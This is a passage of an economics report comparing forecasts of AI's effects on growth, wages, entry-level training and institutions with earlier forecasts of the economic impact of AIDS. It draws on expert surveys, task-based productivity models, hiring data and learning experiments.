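The column is only a rough comparison because it mixes total factor productivity, output per worker and GDP, but the differences between those measures are small compared with the range of 0.07 to 30. Some people who build AI also give forecasts near the top of the range. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year.

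Cunningham argues that forecasts differ because forecasters, who mostly agree about the economics, disagree about how capable AI will become. If he is right, the disagreement should shrink as people see what AI can do.

### What the experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer the questions. They forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first according to their own view of the future and then assuming that one of three scenarios for AI in 2030 had come true.

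In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI beats people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The slow scenario already looks easy to reach, since by late 2026 AI models could often finish software jobs of a day or more.

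The forecasts that assume a scenario are conditional projections, like Epstein's projection of AIDS deaths without treatment. The table gives each group's median and combines the AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
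| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For comparison, GDP had grown by 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years, and 62.6 percent of adults were in the labour force in early 2025. The economists were slightly more optimistic than most government and private forecasters, who expect growth of about 2 percent. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. American wealth was last that concentrated in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

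Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and AI may spread unevenly because some work still depends on people. They also expected ageing, trade wars and lower immigration to offset some of the gains, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit how fast companies could use AI. Some thought that unrest or a mass exit from work might reduce GDP in the rapid scenario. The most optimistic respondents expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

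The economists were very uncertain about the rapid scenario, and their typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon it would arrive. This contradicts Cunningham and means that better AI will not resolve the disagreement by itself. The sample was small, and participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, though adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

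### Adding up tasks

Most of the low and middling forecasts come from one multiplication. The gain in TFP is roughly

labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work actually done with AI × cost saving on it

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 20 percent of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He expected labour costs on those tasks to fall by 27 percent. If a firm has costs of $100, of which $60 is pay, the automated tasks account for $2.76 of the pay, and the firm saves 27 percent of that, or 75 cents. Acemoglu's own total was a saving of 0.71 percent over ten years, which implies that pay is slightly less than 60 percent of costs. He thought this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, so he cut the figure to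 0.53 percent to allow for harder ones.

The method is sound for small changes. It rests on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of something raises productivity across the economy in proportion to its share of spending. The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points of added productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

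Korinek, Jones and colleagues have since built the formula into a fuller model that includes unemployment, wages and capital. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in September 2026. They model three scenarios but don't assign probabilities to them.

| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
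|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is almost exactly what Acemoglu gave in 2024 as an upper limit, except that it arrives in about six years instead of ten. The paper estimates that, as of mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of tasks and does a tenth of the work on them. With the paper's starting range for the gain on each task, the formula gives a rise in TFP of 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far, a third to a half of Acemoglu's limit for the decade.

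Capabilities have moved faster still. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on a test of real software repairs rose from 55 to 81 percent within about a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a review, cites an estimate that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every seven months. If that pace held from Acemoglu's paper to the end of 2026, the length would have grown more than twentyfold. Economists' attitudes have changed too. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the New York Times's chief economics correspondent, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness".

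GDP rises by much more than TFP in these scenarios because firms respond to AI by building more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which accounts for most of the gap between the 3.1 percent rise in TFP and the 8.3 percent rise in GDP.

### Capital dilution in reverse

In the standard Solow forecasts, AIDS left survivors with more capital each, which raised their wages. AI that does people's jobs has the opposite effect in this model, because it adds workers to the same stock of capital.

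Suppose capital receives a third of income, so that output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. AI systems then do as much work as all human workers put together, while K stays the same. L doubles, so output rises by 59 percent (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). Output per unit of labour falls by 21 percent (1.59 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.79), and so does the wage, because every worker, human or artificial, now has half as much capital.

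The return on capital also rises by 59 percent, and people keep saving out of a larger income, so capital grows until it has doubled as well. The table uses the same pace of adjustment as the AIDS example, in which each year 5 percent of capital wears out and the human workforce grows by 2 percent. Output and wages equal 100 on the path without AI.

| | Without AI | At once | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
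|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 159 | 175 | 185 | 200 |
| Wage | 100 | 79 | 88 | 92 | 100 |
| Human workers' share of income | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Even in the long run, human workers earn only what they would have earned without the machines and the AI, and the owners of the machines and the AI receive the whole gain. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once the country has built enough capital for everyone. If the robots have a different mix of skills, people as a whole gain from trading with them, though workers in the jobs that suit robots best may still lose.

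AI's effect on income per person is not the exact reverse of that of AIDS. AIDS reduced both the workforce and the number of people sharing the output, whereas AI adds work without adding people. Population growth therefore doesn't offset the gain in GDP per person, so a forecast of almost no effect has to assume that AI will do little of the economy's work.

The example also assumes that AI labour needs no capital, though it runs on chips, buildings and power stations. Korinek and colleagues model AI taking over a task as capital replacing labour, so AI increases the demand for capital. They then vary how readily the supply of capital responds.

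| Extra capital when its rental price rises 1% | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (their main assumption) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

AI is equally capable in every row, so whether the average worker gains or loses depends on how quickly the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured for a shock of this kind. Haacker's AIDS example depended on a similar assumption, since the loss of output was seven times larger when capital could leave the country. The effects also differ by occupation. In the main version of the extreme scenario, wages in office and professional work are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher, and nearly one in five office and professional workers is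 unemployed.

### When machines can build machines

The forecasts of 18 or 30 percent growth need one more step. In an ordinary economy, piling up machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many people to run them. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, that limit disappears. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, gives a simple formula for growth in such an economy:

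growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, 5 percent of machines wear out each year and people invest 20 percent of output, growth is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year. If people invest 40 percent, growth is 15 percent. Growth reaches 30 percent if people invest 35 percent and a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year. Very fast growth therefore depends on how much people invest and how productive the machines are, as well as on full automation.

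Wages can rise for a long time before they collapse. Trammell and Korinek explain why with a model in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the remaining ones, which become the bottleneck and pay well. This continues as long as each automated task has at least as much capital as each remaining task has labour. Suppose there are 100 units of capital and 50 of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. The condition holds until two thirds of tasks are automated. Beyond that point there is too little capital for all the automated tasks, so some people go back to doing tasks that machines can do, and their pay falls towards what a machine costs. This is capital dilution again, and it is why Korinek and Suh's 18 percent forecast includes a fall in wages of about 85 percent.

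In GATE, a model published by Epoch AI, companies buy computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. With its standard settings, the world economy is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, who helped build the model, said he did not personally expect that kind of growth in the United States so soon. The model assumes a planner who invests whatever would benefit households most over their lifetimes, which for AI in 2025 comes to about $25 trillion. Real investors were arguing about whether a fiftieth of that, $500 billion, was too much. At least part of the 30 percent therefore comes from an assumption about investors that was already false when the model was published.

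The main objection to these forecasts is that whatever stays scarce will limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the case made by the economist Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the 2026 scenarios with Korinek. A process can go only as fast as its slowest step. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed at about 2 percent. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so free and unlimited software would not transform it. Jones calculates that even if AI replaced all mental work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent.

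That figure depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, measured by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. If half of the inputs become unlimited and the other half stay as they are, a standard formula gives Jones's 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, the value in the 2026 scenarios, output doubles, and at 0.8 it rises sixteenfold. Korinek and colleagues report that published estimates run from below one to above one. Two forecasters who agree about everything AI will be able to do could therefore differ by a factor of thirteen about output, if one assumes 0.2 and the other 0.8.

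Land and raw materials could also hold growth back, but Trammell and Korinek think this constraint is weak for now because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If that share were 5 percent and machines did everything else, technical progress of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when capital receives a third of income. Wages could still stagnate or fall towards zero if machines became perfect substitutes for people. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that adding other obstacles to GATE, such as nervous investors and slow job changes, reduced growth less than GATE's builders expected. They recommend moderate confidence, since they find it hard to justify treating explosive growth as either impossible or certain.

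AI might also speed up research. In the 2026 scenarios, this has little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise be. The researchers call this estimate a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own improvement.

### What the models hold fixed

| | Task calculations | Models of AI as labour |
|---|---|---|
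| Tasks | The list of tasks people do today, with new ones absent or appearing at a set rate | Machines eventually do every task, including any new ones |
| Skills | Workers keep their skills, and those who change occupation earn the normal wage there at once | The supply and quality of human labour stay the same |
| Saving | Left out, or a fixed response of capital to its price | A fixed rate, or a planner who invests the ideal amount |
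| Institutions | Markets, courts and banks work as they do now | The same |
| Policy | Little beyond the speed of adoption | No limits on AI and no redistribution |

Some forecasters have tried changing one of these assumptions. An IMF team estimated that regulation could cut Europe's gains from AI by more than 30 percent. Trammell and Korinek consider what happens to saving when income shifts from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more. But Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out politics, catastrophes and financial crises, all of which could matter in any scenario.

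The AIDS forecasts suggest that policy deserves more attention than it gets. Nearly half of the GDP loss that Arndt and Lewis projected for South Africa came from their guess that the government would borrow to pay for care. In the extreme AI scenario, keeping the incomes of office and professional workers where they would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP. A government could raise that money by taxing the owners of AI, borrowing or cutting other spending. These options would affect investment differently, and the model includes none of them. Most AIDS models also took skills and institutions for granted, which raises separate problems.

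The fixed assumptions may explain why economists in the expert survey forecast much slower growth than the model of Korinek and colleagues. The survey's rapid scenario describes AI at least as capable as the model's extreme scenario, and adds robots, which the extreme scenario leaves out. Yet the economists' median forecast for growth is 3.3 percent in the late 2020s, while the model gives 15.4 percent in the year to 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from assumptions about adoption. The economists were told that law, custom and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, while the extreme scenario assumes that people already use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect.

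### What American statistics can show so far

American total factor productivity grew by about 1 percent a year over the five years to 2025, according to historical data in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of income at about 60 percent today. Trammell and Korinek wrote in 2025 that growth was not speeding up, and that any rise in capital's share of income was modest and probably had causes other than AI.

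These figures rule out an economy that was already taking off by 2025, but little else. If AI has raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024, as the task formula suggests, it has added less than 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. GDP also misses some of what AI produces, as it missed the nursing that relatives did for people with AIDS. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes a paper that values the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, under 1 percent of GDP, and argues that the statistics miss most of its improvement in quality.

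Models that treat AI as labour predict that labour's share of income will fall, but that share had been falling for decades before chatbots came into use, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, labour's share falls by 0.6 percentage points by 2030, which would be hard to notice. In their substantial scenario, it falls by four points, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

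Bloom and Mahal found no effect of AIDS on growth in data that ended before most of the deaths, and a forecaster who relies on today's figures for AI could miss a later effect in the same way. Nearly all of the divergence among the 2026 scenarios comes after 2027. Trammell and Korinek add that if AI begins to automate research, growth could speed up with very little warning in the economic data. Until then, the inputs to the task formula are more informative than GDP, because researchers can measure how much work people do with AI, and how much time it saves them, years before the effect shows up in national income.

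## Could AI interrupt the passing on of skills or weaken institutions?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth, like most AIDS growth models, take for granted that workers will have skills and institutions will function. AI could undermine both assumptions. If it does the simple work on which beginners learn, there may be fewer experts a generation later. Governments and employers may also have less reason to look after people if AI does most of the work. American firms have already hired fewer young people into jobs that AI can do, but nobody has yet shown a decline in expertise. The argument about institutions still rests almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence.

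### How beginners pay for their training

Much of what a good lawyer or surgeon knows is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, so beginners learn it by working beside someone who has it. Gary Becker pointed out that firms won't pay to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. Most trainees can't pay either. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that professional firms get around this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts.

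If AI reviews the contracts for next to nothing, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", as the economist Luis Rayo puts it in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). But AI also makes a fully trained lawyer more productive, so a firm has more to gain from training one. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares these effects by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a beginner who knows just enough to do better than AI alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is sure to be at least as profitable as before AI.

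Suppose the beginner produces $100,000 of legal work a year. If a trained associate produces $300,000, the ratio is 3 and the career path is safe. If the associate produces $200,000, the ratio is 2, so the firm has less knowledge to sell and shortens the training. Further progress in AI could then end the career path.

### A model of skills across generations

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that skills can decline even if every beginner still finds a job and a teacher. In the 2026 revision, an expert's project involves 2.7 units of routine work. Machines do 1 unit and each beginner can do 1, so each expert needs 1.7 beginners. If there are 100 experts and 100 beginners, the 59 best experts employ all the beginners, and the other 41 have nobody to work with and produce nothing.

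Each beginner picks up exactly the skill of the expert he works for. When the beginners become the experts, the methods of the weakest 41 have disappeared and those of the best have spread. This is the only source of growth in the model. In each generation, output grows by a factor of

(beginners per expert)^θ

where θ, which Ide sets at 0.5, measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. With 1.7 beginners per expert, the factor is 1.30.

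Now suppose machines become able to do another half unit of the routine work, twice as well as beginners. Each expert then needs only 1.2 beginners, so it takes 83 experts to employ all 100 beginners. Output immediately rises by 68 percent, because the machines are better (a factor of 1.41) and 24 more experts are working (a factor of 1.19). But more beginners now learn from mediocre experts, so growth slows to a factor of 1.10 per generation.

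| Generations after the change | Output compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | −16% |
| 5 | −30% |

In this example, the best experts automate too much because beginners' wages cannot fall below zero, so beginners cannot pay the full value of working beside a great expert. Total entry-level employment never changes, so the problem would not show up in job figures.

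Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. In the 2025 version he used more realistic ones, and derived a formula for the growth that automation costs each year:

growth lost = 1.02 × [1 − (1 − a × 0.65²)^(0.5/20)]

Here a is the share of entry-level work that AI takes over. Ide assumed that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, that 65 percent of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and that people spend twenty years as beginners and twenty as experts. Automating 5 percent of entry-level work then lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by 0.35 points. Ide's low estimate of the one-off gain from automating 30 percent is 7 percent, which the slower growth would cancel in about twenty years. After a century, output would be 16 to 20 percent lower than without AI.

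He left out the forces that might offset the loss, and some could reverse it. If machines save experts enough time on supervision, the best experts may take on more projects and work with more beginners than before. New kinds of work for beginners would also speed up growth. Automating tasks that teach beginners nothing does not harm skills.

### Could the loss feed on itself?

Some recent models of AI contain a counterpart to the poverty trap in Bell and colleagues' model of AIDS. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe an economy in which workers learn by doing tasks, and the skilled ones become managers who use AI to create new tasks. This economy can settle into either of two states. In the better one, cheaper AI helps managers create work for beginners, who in turn become better managers. In the worse one, firms automate most of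 the beginners' work, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero.

Firms earn about the same profits in both states, so they have little reason to steer towards the better one, and workers bear nearly all the loss. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage the creation of new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising task creation instead.

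*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice affects the knowledge a community shares. Someone who studies finance to invest her own savings learns about her own needs and about how markets work, and what she learns about markets can help other people. If an AI adviser picks her investments, she makes better decisions without studying, but she adds nothing to the shared knowledge. In the model, if people readily give up studying and the advice is accurate enough, that shared knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run.

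There is some sign of this on the website Stack Overflow, where programmers post fewer questions and answers now that they can ask a chatbot. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25 percent fall. But people who stop posting may still be learning. The model's result depends on how readily people give up the effort of learning when AI advises them, which nobody has measured.

The same critique objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues already mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI generate some of its own data, the trap remained, but knowledge no longer fell to zero. If AI's data could fully replace what people learn, their result would not hold.

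A different objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that the model has no overlapping generations. Its population is a series of identical cohorts, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. The relatives who raised AIDS orphans played much the same part, and models of the epidemic that left them out exaggerated the damage.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

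The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, at a constant set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier.

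Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, and it held steady or grew where people use AI as an aid. These results are consistent with AI replacing beginners and helping experts.

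Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represents large firms. Some critics blame the rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 that higher rates do not explain why the decline was so concentrated among beginners, and in the later data the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

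Other studies have mixed results. Ide reports that Hosseini and Lichtinger found 9 percent lower junior employment at American firms that adopted generative AI than at firms that did not, with no change for senior staff. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, lists similar findings from the United States and Britain. But Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers, and Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings in Denmark, where chatbots were already common at work.

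Ide's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the ADP gap could slow growth. If the exposed occupations hold two fifths of entry-level jobs, a 19 percent shortfall there is nearly 8 percent of all entry-level jobs. Growth would then fall by about 0.08 percentage points a year, slightly more than Acemoglu expects AI to add a year over the next decade. This calculation leans pessimistic because it treats the whole gap as automation and ignores whatever young people learn in the jobs they find instead.

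None of these researchers has tracked what the missing juniors went on to learn. The nearest evidence comes from people who started work in bad years unrelated to AI. Ide cites Oyer, who found that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found that people who entered work in hard times had lower skills as adults, even though they had stayed in education longer. So a poor start can do lasting damage, but recessions also reduce pay and job security, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of AI.

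### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

AI could also harm skills by doing the work that beginners are supposed to practise on. Researchers usually test this by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of a group and then examining everybody without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on the later test and did not finish significantly faster. Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people in total. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), people did better while they had AI and then about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. A drop of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

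Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

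How people use AI seems to account for much of the disagreement. Most of the students asked it to explain things, and they kept their gains, but the 9 percent who mainly had it write for them lost theirs within the week. In the other two sets of trials, people who asked for finished answers also did worst. But people chose how to use AI, so those who delegated may simply have been less interested in learning. The students also had a fixed amount of time, whereas someone who can stop when the essay is done may use AI to study less.

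Some evidence suggests that AI interrupts the passing on of skills. A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes a study of an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the problems that were easy to paste relative to those with graphs. Walker and colleagues found 52 studies that could test cause and effect, and none established whether gains from AI last beyond a few days or weeks.

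Most of this research is about people learning something new, and much less of it is about whether experts lose skills they already have. One result is mildly reassuring. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant, and that the senior lawyers' unassisted writing improved afterwards, while the junior lawyers' did not.

### If AI becomes the expert, does the loss matter?

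AI may teach beginners as well as take over their tasks. A beginner who can question an AI tutor at any hour, or study thousands of worked cases, may need less time beside a human expert. In Ide's 2025 version, AI assistants that give beginners expert advice offset part of the loss, but they also give beginners less reason to take low-paid jobs to learn. The students who asked AI to explain things are evidence that it can help people learn, while the developers who delegated to it are evidence that it can interrupt learning.

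AI might also do the expert work itself, and then a shortage of human experts would hardly affect output. Losing 0.35 points of growth a year is trivial next to the 18 extra points that Korinek and Suh forecast. The loss of skills matters most to GDP if AI becomes able to do beginners' work but stalls before it can do experts' work. The shortage would take ten or twenty years to appear, and AI has been improving much faster than that, so the shortage may never become important for output. This is a reasonable bet, but it depends on a forecast of AI progress, not on the skills data.

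Even then, somebody has to judge when AI's work is reliable, and Ide thinks this will keep much existing human knowledge valuable. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) treats this judgement as a skill people learn by doing simple work first. A firm could end up with AI writing all its software and nobody on the staff able to tell whether the software is safe.

If AI can do everyone's work, however, people lose more than a way to learn. They also lose much of their bargaining power.

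### Would governments and firms still serve people?

A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and an employer who needs skilled staff has to pay and treat them well. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's influence over the economy and the state depends partly on being needed in this way. As AI takes over their work, people could gradually lose that influence without any single breakthrough or hostile AI, because each firm or ministry would choose the cheaper and better option. They think the loss could become permanent, and they class it as an existential catastrophe.

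Taxes illustrate the first step. In the earlier example of AI labour, output eventually doubles and the human share of income falls from 67 to 33 percent. Suppose the government taxes all income at 30 percent. Before AI, it collects $30 from every $100 of output, $20 of it from workers. Once that output has doubled to $200, it collects $60, and workers still pay $20. The government then depends on workers for one third of its revenue, down from two thirds.

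AIDS had the reverse effect. It slowed the growth of tax revenue and made healthy workers scarcer, so African governments needed their remaining workers at least as much as before. The survival of those governments is therefore weak evidence for or against this argument. The behaviour of employers is more relevant. South African firms did least for casual workers, who were cheap to replace. This is what one would expect if firms look after people in proportion to how much they need them.

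But people have sources of influence besides their work and taxes. Pensioners do almost no paid work, and rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. During the worst years of AIDS, citizens' groups in southern Africa grew stronger with money from foreign donors, who did not need African workers or their taxes. Many governments funded by oil are not very responsive to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The state of a country's institutions before the money arrives seems to matter a good deal.

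*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. That assumption may be wrong, because AI companies depend on chip factories, electricity grids and courts that enforce contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough, progress in AI would probably slow too. But a state could still run well while no longer serving most of its people, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

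There is little direct evidence because the change has hardly begun. American governments kept spending on schools and pensions while labour's share of income fell slowly over several decades. That is slight evidence against the idea that small declines do much harm, but it can't show what would happen if the share fell from today's 60 percent to 20 percent.

### How the dangers compare with AIDS

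| | AIDS and skills | AI and skills | AIDS and institutions | AI and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Down | Down if AI replaces beginners, up if it teaches them | Down, as staff died and revenue grew more slowly | More revenue, less need for workers |
| Speed | Deaths about ten years after infection, lower output decades later | Hiring changed within three years, fewer experts after ten or twenty | Within about a decade | As fast as AI takes over paid work |
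| Hit first | Orphans, and children whose families expected early deaths | People in their early twenties in exposed jobs | Small clinics and town councils | Workers who are easiest to replace |
| Possible offsets | Relatives, then drugs | AI tutors, new tasks for beginners, subsidised training | Spare staff, foreign donors | Votes, wider ownership of AI |

The most extreme assumptions in AIDS forecasts about how skills are passed on were wrong. Orphans lost far less schooling than Young assumed, because somebody usually took them in. AI forecasters could be making the same mistake if they assume that beginners without a traditional first job learn nothing. Universities may teach more of what firms used to teach, and some beginners will learn at smaller firms or from AI.

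Relatives took in AIDS orphans because they felt obliged to, but firms have no similar obligation to graduates they never hired, so the comparison is less reassuring here. AI also worsens the problem Becker identified, that whoever pays for training may not get the benefit.

AIDS also reduced schooling among children with two living parents, apparently because their families expected shorter lives, and students might respond to AI in the same way. In the earlier example, the epidemic cut the value of an extra year of school from about $1,640 to $1,260. If a student expects AI to wipe out the extra pay after twenty years, that year of school is worth about $1,210, even at normal death rates. On these invented figures, this belief would discourage schooling slightly more than the epidemic did.

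The belief could do this even if it turned out to be false. Expectations can recover within a few years, as they did in Malawi when treatment arrived, but skills take longer. *Execution and Evaluation* predicts that the fields that lost their entry-level work first will be the first to run short of mid-career people with good judgement, about one cohort later. People whom firms did not hire in 2023 would have reached mid-career in the mid-2030s.

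## How should a forecaster model a shock that may change the economy's structure?

A forecaster can't know in advance which economic relationships a deep shock will change, but can find out which ones the forecast depends on. Most AIDS economists built their forecasts on one main set of assumptions. A forecast is more useful if it states its conditions, shows how the result changes with each assumption, and gives probabilities for what governments and manufacturers might do. Economists have worked on the problem of forecasting through such changes since the 1970s, and their results suggest that a more elaborate model rarely solves it.

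### Why past relationships stop holding

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that nobody could judge a new policy by feeding it into a model fitted to past data. People act on their expectations, so a policy that changes those expectations also changes the relationships the model estimated, and the old estimates no longer apply. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

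One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected the credit to last forever. But a firm that expects it to end next year has a reason to buy machines early. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. He calculated that its effect would be about 4.5 times the earlier estimate, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce that figure.

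African parents cut back on their children's schooling when they expected shorter lives, so data from before the AIDS epidemic could not show how families would behave during it.

Lucas wrote mainly about policy, but *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that technological breakthroughs and institutional changes can also make estimated relationships unstable. Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that Lucas's critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, while Lindé found in 2001 that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that small policy changes do little harm to a model because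 the public takes a long time to notice them. That argument covers only small changes, so it gives little reassurance about forecasts of AI that may do a large share of the economy's work.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argued that forecasts usually fail for a simpler reason, a shift in averages. If growth has averaged 2 percent and the average moves to 5, a model built around the old average will forecast about three points too low every year. A change in how people respond to events, with no change in the averages, causes no such steady error and is hard to detect. In one of his simulations, almost every relationship between two variables reversed direction halfway through the data, and the standard tests detected this less than a quarter of the time. So a forecaster may see quickly that AI has raised average growth but miss a change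 in how much families save or study.

### Forecasting through a change of regime

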